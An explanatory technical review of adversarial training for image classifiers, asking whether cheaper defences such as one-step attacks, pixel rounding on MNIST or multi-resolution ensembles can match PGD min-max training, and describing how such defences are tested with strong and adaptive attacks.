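# Whether cheaper methods can replace min-max adversarial training for robustness

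## What min-max adversarial training does, what it costs, and what a replacement must match

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning model, most often an image classifier, to keep its answer when someone slightly alters the input to fool it. In the min-max form, standard since 2017, the trainer alters images to fool the network at every training step, then trains the network to classify them correctly. It is one of the few defences that have survived serious attack. However, it often takes about ten times as long as ordinary training, so researchers have proposed many methods that need less computation, some of which don't use attacks at all. To judge these methods, we need to know what min-max training computes and how much robustness it provides.

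### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would push a network to a chosen wrong label, and for every network they studied they found changes that people can hardly see. The direction of a change matters much more than its size, since random changes do far less harm even when they are larger. On handwritten digits, networks still classified about half the images correctly when noise made them nearly unreadable, while adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero.

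Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, which defines the changes the attacker may make and what the attacker knows. Here the attacker usually knows everything about the network. A norm measures the size of the change, and the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits it. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the l0 norm is the number of pixels altered. For example, changing a three-pixel image by (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) gives an l-infinity norm of 0.1, an l2 norm of about 0.17 and an l0 norm of 3.

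Five datasets recur in this literature. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so 8/255 is about 0.03.

| Dataset | Content | Classes | Numbers per image | Usual l-infinity budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, greyscale | 10 | 784 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 10 | 3,072 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs | 100 | 3,072 | 8/255 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | reduced ImageNet photographs | 200 | 12,288 | mostly 8/255 |
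| ImageNet | photographs, usually cropped to 224 × 224 | 1,000 | 150,528 | 4/255 |

The CIFAR and ImageNet budgets come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models that also sets an l2 budget of 0.5 for the two CIFAR datasets. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) still uses 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Budgets for ImageNet vary more. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) includes models at 4/255, 8/255 and an l2 budget of 3, while other work goes no higher than 2/255. ImageNet results at different budgets are not comparable.

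MNIST's perturbation budget is about ten times CIFAR-10's because MNIST images are nearly black and white, so a digit stays readable when every pixel changes by 0.3. Above 0.5, robust classification is impossible because the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack within the budget. This is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the named one failed. Croce and colleagues note that computing the worst case exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Certified accuracy gives a lower bound by counting only the images that the network provably classifies correctly under every permitted change.

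### The objective

Ordinary training looks for network parameters θ that make the loss L small on average, where the loss is a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the worst permitted version of each image in place of the image itself:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

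Here x is an image, y its correct label and δ the change. In the inner maximisation, the attacker finds the change that raises the loss most with the network fixed. In the outer minimisation, the trainer adjusts θ to lower the loss at those changes. Because the max is inside the min, the attacker moves second and knows θ, as the tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* stresses, so a defence that relies on the attacker not knowing θ does not solve this problem.

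Min-max training is attractive because if the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted change to that image can raise the loss much. But nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners estimate it with an attack, which gives only a lower bound. Reducing that bound doesn't necessarily reduce the maximum, because a network can learn to have low loss at the points a weak attack finds and high loss elsewhere in the permitted region.

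The outer half needs the gradient of a maximum. Danskin's theorem lets the trainer compute it by finding the worst change, holding it constant, and taking the ordinary gradient with respect to θ there. Strictly, the theorem requires an exact maximiser and a loss without kinks, and neural-network training meets neither condition. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this but report that the loss on attacked images still falls steadily during training. In practice, according to the tutorial, the theorem seems to hold more closely when the inner search is better.

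### The first-order shortcut

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, had already derived a very cheap inner search, and most later shortcuts rest on their argument. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For a small change δ,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Under an l-infinity budget each pixel has its own allowance, whatever the other pixels do, so the maximisation splits into one small problem per pixel. The largest value of gᵢδᵢ with δᵢ between −ε and ε is ε|gᵢ|, which the attacker gets by moving the pixel the full distance in the direction of the gradient's sign. Summing over the pixels gives

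$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} g\cdot\delta = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1, \qquad \text{at } \delta^* = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

where the l1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g. Take g = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1. The best change is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), and the loss rises by 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08, which is 0.1 times 0.8. Adding this change to the image is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It costs one forward and one backward pass through the network. With an l2 budget of the same size the best change points along g itself, and the gain is ε times the l2 norm of g, about 0.055 here; the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes the corresponding attack.

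The sum also explains why invisible changes are enough to fool a network. The worst change of ε per pixel shifts the output of a linear unit with n weights of average size m by εmn, so the damage grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays the same. Changes with random signs mostly cancel. In the example, the average change in the loss over the eight sign patterns is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar difference when training on MNIST, where an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training with random ±ε noise on every pixel left the error at 86.2%, whereas training on a mixture of clean and FGSM images reduced it to 17.9%.

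The formula gives two ways to reduce computation. A trainer can use the single step ε·sign(g) as the attack, or skip the attack and add ε‖g‖₁ to the loss as a penalty. Both are sound as long as g stays roughly constant across the permitted region. For logistic regression, a linear model with two classes, the FGSM change is exactly the worst permitted change.

For deep networks the approximation can fail badly. Suppose that in the example the loss rises with the first pixel only until that pixel has moved by 0.02, and then falls at the same rate. The full step of 0.1 now changes the loss by 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03 through that pixel, which cancels the 0.03 gained on the other two. FGSM therefore leaves the loss unchanged, although a different change within the budget would raise it by 0.04. An attack in steps of 0.02 would reach the first pixel's turning point in one step and stay near it.

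Real networks do bend like this. A network built from piecewise-linear units divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses significantly more boundaries than a path in a random direction. Mądry and colleagues found that when the perturbation budget ε is small, the loss is often linear enough for FGSM to land close to where a stronger attack would, but that at larger ε it is not.

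### PGD training and its cost

Projected gradient descent (PGD) improves on the single-step attack by taking many short steps and recomputing the gradient after each. PGD training runs this attack inside the training loop. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) gives pseudocode for it. With a random start, one update of the network goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of images and give each a random starting change δ, with every entry between −ε and ε.
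2. Run the network forward on x + δ and backward to the pixels, which yields the gradient g at that point.
3. Add α·sign(g) to δ, where the step size α is smaller than ε.
4. Clip every entry of δ back into the interval from −ε to ε. This is the projection. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack has taken K steps.
6. Run the network forward and backward once more on x + δ, this time to the parameters, and update θ.

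The next batch starts again from a fresh δ, because the old one fitted a network that no longer exists.

Each attack step needs a complete forward and backward pass, which takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step. An update with K attack steps therefore takes K + 1 passes, including the training pass. With K = 10, an update takes 11 gradient passes instead of 1, and an epoch over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images needs 550,000 image gradients instead of 50,000. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) and *Exploring Model Robustness with Adaptive Networks and Improved Adversarial Training* (2020) both count K + 1. Wong and colleagues leave out the training pass and count K, which makes little difference at ten steps but gives one pass instead of two at a single step.

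The count covers a single update, but the total computation for a run also depends on how many updates the network needs and how large it is. Shafahi and colleagues put the usual slowdown at 3 to 30 times, and *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) mentions cases where training to convergence takes close to 100 times as long. Adversarial training can also require a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues applied PGD training to very small MNIST networks, the networks predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked. On CIFAR-10, widening the layers tenfold raised clean accuracy after PGD training from 79.4% to 87.3%, and robust accuracy from 43.7% to 45.8%.

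Reducing K, the number of PGD steps, is the obvious way to save compute, but it has a known risk. *FreeLB* (2019), a paper on language models, cites a finding by Qin and colleagues that PGD training with few steps leaves a strongly curved loss surface, which stronger attacks can exploit.

### What the expensive method achieved

Since PGD finds only local maxima, it was not obvious in 2017 that training against it would protect against other attacks. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The maxima it found were far apart but had nearly equal losses, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such "first-order" attacks.

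Their MNIST network, which they trained with 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.3, reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% robust accuracy under the strongest attack they ran, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The same network after ordinary training scored 99.2% on clean images and 6.4% under FGSM alone. For CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255. Their results for the wide network show what each kind of training bought:

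| Training of the wide CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM images | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD images | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The middle row shows how a high score for a method that uses less compute can mislead. The network trained on FGSM images did better on attacked images than on clean ones, but it failed on every test image once the attack took more than one step. PGD training, in the bottom row, lowered clean accuracy by eight points, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

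The conjecture about first-order attacks has held up only in part, because PGD has proved more reliable for training networks than for testing them. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed that ordinary PGD can overstate robustness because its step size is fixed and the gradient of its usual loss vanishes when a network is very confident. They retested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning, and a variant that takes slightly more compute. In all cases but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. They also counted adversarial training among the few defences that nobody had defeated.

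### What a replacement must match

A method can replace PGD training if it matches PGD training's robust accuracy under strong attacks, keeps similar clean accuracy, and uses less total compute, and if all of this still holds on harder data.

An evaluation must report robust and clean accuracy together because either is easy to get alone. An attack can't change the answer of a classifier that labels every image "cat", but that classifier is right on only a tenth of CIFAR-10. The evaluation must also use a strong attack suited to the defence, because some defences only make gradients useless to the attacker (gradient masking), and input changes that fool the model still exist.

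Total compute covers both training and use. It depends on the number of passes per update, the number of updates, the size of the network, and any work that the method moves elsewhere. A defence that needs no attacks in training but runs a slow search on every test image has only moved the computation to test time.

PGD training's accuracy under attack falls on harder data, from 89.3% on MNIST to 45.8% on CIFAR-10, and Shafahi and colleagues measured 22.8% for a 7-step version on CIFAR-100. A replacement therefore can't be expected to match its own MNIST accuracy on photographs, but it must match PGD training there at the same budget. Even CIFAR-10 may be a poor guide to larger images. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since simple detectors catch nearly all of its images, and that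 such attacks become even easier to detect as resolution rises. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient. These criticisms of the benchmark are fair, but a replacement must still match PGD training on it.

The candidates differ in whether they keep an attack in training. Rounding pixels, solving the worst case exactly in simple models, building a classifier from a model of the data, and adding penalties or noise all do without one. Each needs some other reason to believe that the whole permitted region is safe, and a plausible mechanism is not enough. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST network, they found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and that each of the three just cut off pixel values below a threshold. A pixel more than ε below the threshold contributes nothing under any permitted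 attack. They copied this and the network's other visible tricks by hand into a network without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. They describe the attempt in only two sentences, so its failure is stronger evidence against a rough copy than against thresholds in general.

One-step attacks, recycled gradients and the reuse of networks that others have already made robust all keep the min-max objective but reduce the computation spent on the inner search. They risk the failure in the middle row of the table, where the search is too weak to find what a real attacker would. They also achieve most of the possible reduction in computation. Compared with PGD training with K = 10, a one-step attack cuts the passes per update from 11 to 2, and removing the attack entirely can cut them only to 1.

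## Testing whether a cheap defence is robust

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, so better attacks can only lower it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested a group of networks trained to disagree with one another. The designers had reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01, using a PGD attack with only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 lowered it to 20%, and 250 steps lowered it to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Repeating the attack three times left 7%. A different attack, which starts from a heavily distorted image and works back towards the original, left 5%, and a few repeats of it left 0%. The 10% figure was therefore too high, even though the PGD attack had converged.

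A single successful attack can break a defence, so its designers have to show that no attack can succeed. This is a bigger problem for defences that skip attacks in training. PGD training at least exposes the network to strong attacks at every update, while the only evidence that a closed-form defence is robust comes from its evaluation.

### Gradient masking

Most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. Gradient masking is a defence's effect of making that gradient useless to an attacker without removing the harmful inputs. The simplest example has one pixel x and a classifier that answers "dark" below 0.5 and "light" from 0.5 upwards. For an image whose correct label is "dark", let the loss be

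$$L(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x < 0.5 \\ 1 & x \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

If x = 0.45 and ε = 0.1, moving the pixel by 0.05 flips the answer, but the slope of L is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist. FGSM therefore adds ε·sign(0) = 0. PGD adds nothing either, however many steps it takes, so the classifier looks robust to both attacks. A random start helps, because a quarter of the permitted interval from 0.35 to 0.55 lies above the jump. But if 20 such pixels all had to cross the jump to flip the answer, a random start would succeed about once in a trillion tries.

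*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) traces gradient masking to three kinds of design: non-differentiable steps or numerical errors that destroy the gradient, randomness at test time that makes it noisy, and very long chains of computation that make it vanish or explode. Overconfidence alone can also cause masking. Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network that kept 89.48% accuracy under an improved version of PGD using the usual cross-entropy loss. The same attack with a different loss, aimed at one wrong class at a time, reduced accuracy to 0.00%.

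For steps, Athalye and colleagues introduced the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the defence unchanged in the forward direction and swaps in a smooth stand-in only when computing the gradient. If a defence first applies a transformation t that leaves the image roughly as it was, and then a network f, the identity function will do as the stand-in:

$$\nabla_x f(t(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=t(x)}$$

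In the one-pixel example, a straight line with slope 1 can stand in for the step. PGD with steps of 0.02 then moves the pixel to 0.47, 0.49 and 0.51, and the real classifier's output changes at 0.51. The gradients are only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack worked much worse, or not at all, when they also used the stand-in on the forward pass.

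### The tests, in order

1. State the threat model: the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the whole defence, including its parameters, though not the random numbers it will draw. A limit on the attacker's computing time doesn't belong here, since a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust.
2. Run PGD with many steps and several random starts, and add steps until accuracy stops falling. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps. An image counts as lost if any run fooled the network at any step.
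3. Run AutoAttack.
4. Replace every part that lacks useful gradients by BPDA. If the defence is random, average the gradient over many draws before each step.
5. Run an attack that uses no gradients.
6. Design an adaptive attack, which is an attack built for this defence after its designers have fixed every detail.

AutoAttack, in step 3, combines four attacks, and an image survives only if all four fail on it.

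| Component | Uses gradients | How it searches |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | yes | PGD on cross-entropy loss; the step size starts at 2ε and halves when progress stalls |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | yes | the same step rule with a rescaled loss, run towards each of nine wrong classes |
| Targeted FAB | yes | looks for the smallest change that reaches each of nine wrong classes |
| Square Attack | no | random search with 5,000 queries to the network |

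The rescaled loss, called the difference of logits ratio, deals with overconfidence. Let z be the network's scores for the classes, y the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ the highest and third-highest scores. In its untargeted form the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

If a model gives three classes scores of 10, 6 and 2 and the first class is correct, the difference of logits ratio loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this loss at −0.5, but it makes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss so small that a computer rounds it to zero.

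Each attack in AutoAttack has failed badly on some network. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models and found that the targeted DLR attack was always within 12 points of the best attack, while APGD-CE was once 89 points behind. On MNIST, Square Attack was usually the strongest. Researchers sometimes shorten the suite to save compute. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword (2026)*, for example, leaves out FAB, uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images and takes 40 steps instead of 100. Weaker attacks tend to give higher robustness scores, so these results are comparable only with those of models tested in the same way.

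The averaging in step 4 goes by the name of expectation over transformation. Before each step the attacker runs the defence n times on the same image, with fresh random draws, and obtains n gradients g₁ to gₙ. The step then follows their mean, which approximates the gradient of the defence's average output:

$$\bar{g} = \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{n}$$

One defence randomly resized and padded each ImageNet image. Its designers' strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they thought it computationally impossible to attack many more of the random choices at once. Athalye and colleagues did this by averaging gradients over the random choices, and accuracy fell to 0%.

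The value of step 5 is clearest for k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero, so that tiny changes to the image make the loss jump. In Croce and Hein's test, accuracy under the three gradient attacks was 39.99%, 32.34% and 79.28%, the last being the same as with no attack. Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%, and the four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, which was still far too high an estimate of robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, and reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

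For step 6, Tramèr and colleagues read the paper and the code, guess which part of the defence is stopping the attack, and target that part with the simplest loss that works. One defence gave each class a binary codeword and trained a group of networks to output its bits. Its code chained several logarithms and exponentials, which made the gradients numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed these operations, changed the loss and repeated the attack, which reduced accuracy from 57% to under 5%. Another defence rejected images whose class scores shifted unusually under noise, and its designers claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each attacked image until its scores resembled those of a clean image from another class, and checked that they still did under noise. The detector caught none of these images.

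### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than multi-step ones. PGD has more chances to find a harmful change than FGSM, so if it does worse it has probably got stuck.
- Black-box attacks, which can't see inside the network, beat white-box attacks, which can.
- Accuracy stays above zero with an unlimited budget, although the attacker could replace the image with one from another class.
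- Random sampling, with perhaps 100,000 tries per image, finds harmful changes that gradient attacks miss.
- A much larger budget doesn't make attacks succeed more often.

The codeword defence showed the third sign. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image grey, and took the falling accuracy curve as evidence that their gradients were sound. Tramèr and colleagues add that an adaptive attack should work substantially better than one that ignores the defence. If the two work about equally well, the adaptive attack is probably poorly suited to the defence.

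The absence of the five signs of gradient masking is weak evidence that a defence is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that researchers had begun to treat them as a sufficient test, although the signs miss some cases of masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) offers a longer checklist, but similarly cautions that a useless defence could satisfy every item and that some of the strongest defences do not.

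### Two rounds of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at the 2018 ICLR conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the threat models the designers had chosen. The defeated defences included thermometer encoding, which is related to pixel quantisation, and PixelDefend, which uses a model of natural images to clean the input before classification. PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

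Both defences whose claims held were forms of adversarial training. PGD training kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, and a less compute-intensive variant that reused adversarial examples from an earlier network kept 15% at half that ε.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with some adaptive evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues selected thirteen defences from three leading conferences and circumvented all of them with existing techniques. They chose each defence to illustrate a different idea, so their results don't give a failure rate for the whole field, but they did report on every defence they initially selected.

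Some of the thirteen defences gave no measurable protection. One filtered MNIST digits through a Fourier-type transform, and its designers claimed over 75% accuracy against an attacker who changes 55 pixels. In the re-evaluation, changing a median of 14.8 pixels was enough to fool it, about the same as for an undefended network. Another defence blended each input with other images. Its designers measured about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their own adaptive attack, but Tramèr and colleagues reduced this to 43.9% by attacking through the blending step. The underlying network was adversarially trained and scored 42.5% without the blending, so nearly all the robustness came from adversarial training.

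### A recent case: "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed a defence that needs no adversarial training. They start from a network pretrained on ImageNet and train it for a few more epochs on CIFAR. The network receives four copies of each image, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with random noise and small random shifts in position, contrast and colour. Each layer also gets its own small classifier, because attacks that fool the last layer often don't fool the earlier ones.

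A rule called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest remaining score from that class's scores, and finally takes the third-highest value for each class. Suppose three layers score an image 5 for cat and 1 for dog, and an attacker has pushed a fourth layer to 5 for cat and 50 for dog. Averaging gives cat 5 and dog 13.25, so the attack succeeds. After CrossMax's two subtractions, the cat and dog scores are (0, −4) in each of the first three layers and (−45, 0) in the fourth. The third-highest values are 0 for cat and −4 for dog, so CrossMax picks cat.

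Fort and Lakshminarayanan's best version combined three such networks. They reported that it reached 71.88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48.16% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack's setting for random models at 8/255, compared with 73.71% and 42.67% for the leading adversarially trained models. They also found that unlimited attacks on the network produced recognisable pictures of the target class, which earlier researchers had seen in robust networks.

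There was already reason to treat the figures with some caution. The CIFAR-10 result comes from 128 images, which gives a standard error of about four points. The same table also lists lower accuracies under the individual attacks (40.63% and 37.32% on CIFAR-100) than for the worst case over several attacks, which can't be higher than the result of any one of them. The likely reason is randomness, since a network that misclassifies an attacked image once may classify it correctly the next time.

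In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first looked for gradient masking. The loss around an image was full of spikes, which largely disappeared when they fixed the random draws. They then retrained the last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found that example only 60% of the time on the modified network.

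For the re-evaluation itself they trained single networks with the released code, since the larger models weren't public, and measured accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD against a copy that averages the layers, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
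| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a copy of the defence without CrossMax. The adversarial examples found this way also fooled the full defence, so CrossMax had mostly been making them harder to find. For comparison, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps 44.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Sampling error on 100 images is about three percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

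The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) showed that the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and measured the 8/255 budget in each round from the previous round's output, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the error, and the table above comes from their corrected version. They now save the attacked images to disk and use a separate script to test them against the original defence and data, a precaution worth copying. Such faults are common enough that Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for the attacks themselves in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, citing unverified implementations and uneven computing budgets.

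Fort reports a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence under correctly bounded attacks. Even if that figure holds, it is less than half the original claim. He also argues that some successful attacks change what an image shows, because a lecture audience misread two attacked images in the same way as the network. This is weak evidence, since the audience saw only two images and was given a short list of possible answers. Zhang and colleagues also found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable.

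### When AutoAttack is enough, and what a certificate adds

Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. It is usually enough for a network that has no randomness, is fully differentiable and differs from a standard one only in how it was trained. On Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, the three gradient attacks left accuracy at 44.75%, 44.28% and 44.75%, while Square Attack, which is usually weaker on photographs, left it at 53.10%. Such close agreement is reassuring, but *Auto-ART (2026)*, a review of robustness testing, cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients at some settings, so it is worth checking for the warning signs here too.

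AutoAttack alone is not enough to test a defence that rounds, randomises or cleans the image, rejects suspicious inputs, or combines outputs in an unusual way. According to the same review, flawed gradients have inflated the scores of diffusion purification, which cleans images with a generative model. AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of defences that add "dummy" classes to attract the attack. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA) (2026)* explains that AutoAttack stops once a dummy class outscores the correct one, even though this does not defeat the defence. To account for stronger attacks, the RobustBench ranking lists the best known estimate of each model's accuracy under attack beside its AutoAttack score, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles (2022)* notes, and the lower figure is the one to use.

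A certificate gives a lower bound on accuracy that holds against every attack within a given budget. One MNIST network in Croce and Hein's tests had a certified accuracy of 93.32% at ε = 0.3 and scored 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its true worst-case accuracy must lie between the two. Certificates on photographs are much weaker. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples (2026)* notes that certificates from random noise typically cover only changes even smaller than those people fail to notice, and take substantial computation. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget, most claims that a low-compute defence is robust still depend on how thoroughly it has been attacked.

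## Rounding the pixels of MNIST

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) describes a defence for MNIST that needs no attacks during training. It rounds every pixel to 0 or 1, then classifies the result with an ordinary convolutional network. The paper reports that this was about as robust as the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. If so, one line of code can replace a 40-step attack at every training update, at least on this dataset. But the claim rests on a few sentences in an appendix, and later researchers tested rounding much more thoroughly.

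### Which pixels an attacker can flip

The defence computes f(r(x)), where f is the network and r rounds each pixel separately:

$$r(x)_i = \begin{cases} 1 & x_i \ge 0.5 \\ 0 & x_i < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can change a pixel's rounded value only if the pixel was originally at least 0.2 and below 0.8.

| Original pixel | Rounds to | Values the attacker can reach | Can the rounded value flip? |
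|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.3 | no |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 to 0.4 | no |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.05 to 0.65 | yes |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 to 1 | no |

MNIST images have few pixels in the vulnerable range. According to Tramèr and colleagues, over 80% of the pixels in an average image are exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The attacker can therefore flip at most about 47 of the 784 pixels, and the other 737 reach the network unchanged. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 82% of pixels are near 0 and 8% near 1, with the rest spread fairly evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. That implies slightly more pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, about 59 per image. Both counts are averages, and some digits have many more grey pixels than others.

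If the attacker could choose which pixels to flip, 47 flips would be plenty. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber et al., 2018) reports that a rounding network's accuracy fell to 38% when an attacker could change any 12 pixels by any amount. Rounding helps under the l-infinity budget because the grey pixels lie mostly along the edges of pen strokes, where a flip makes the stroke slightly thicker or thinner. The arithmetic therefore shows that the attacker can make only limited changes to the network's input, but it doesn't prove that the network's answer will stay the same.

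### The reported accuracy, and stronger attacks

Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence with white-box iterative FGSM, which is PGD without a random start, and measured an error of at most 11.4%. That leaves at least 88.6% accuracy, against 89.3% for the PGD-trained network. The comparison favours rounding, because the 89.3% comes from the strongest attack that Mądry and colleagues ran. Their network had 93.2% accuracy against a single run of 40 steps.

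Rounding also masks gradients, so an attack that used exact ones would have left every image unchanged. The error did rise, so the attack must have got around the rounding, but the appendix doesn't explain how. The obvious way is BPDA with the identity function in place of rounding, but even that gives poor directions. The gradient approximates the effect of a small change to the network's input, whereas each rounded pixel changes by 1 if the original crosses 0.5 and otherwise stays the same.

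Schott and colleagues ran a much broader set of attacks on a network that they had trained on rounded images. Some used the identity stand-in, some estimated gradients numerically, and others came from different networks. They also trimmed each successful attack by moving every altered pixel either back to its original value or to exactly 0.5, which shrinks the change without affecting the classifier's decision. At a budget of 0.3 they found:

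| Attack | Rounding network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Transferred from other networks | 85% | 92% |
| FGSM | 77% | 93% |
| Iterative FGSM | 70% | 90% |
| DeepFool (seeks the nearest class boundary), estimated gradients | 67% | 90% |
| Best l-infinity attack for each image | 64% | 88% |

Iterative FGSM alone left 70% accuracy here, compared with 88.6% in the original test. The difference could come from the networks, the attack settings or the treatment of the rounding step, but the appendix gives too little detail to tell which. Eykholt and colleagues measured 74.64% for their own rounding network, up from 0% without rounding, so the original figure looks too high for rounding networks in general. Rounding does protect a network and adds almost no computation, but on the best evidence it falls 24 points short of PGD training.

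In the abstract of the same paper, Schott and colleagues describe the PGD-trained network as not much better than rounding. That is true by another measure they use, the median size of the smallest successful change, which was 0.34 for both networks. But the two networks' results differ greatly at the usual budget of 0.3.

### Checking every flip

Rounding makes the worst case easier to state. The attacker can set each vulnerable pixel to 0 or 1 independently of the others, so an image with k such pixels has 2ᵏ rounded versions, and the classifier is robust on that image if it labels all of them correctly. With k = 47 there are about 140 trillion versions, and a computer classifying a million per second would need four and a half years to check one test image.

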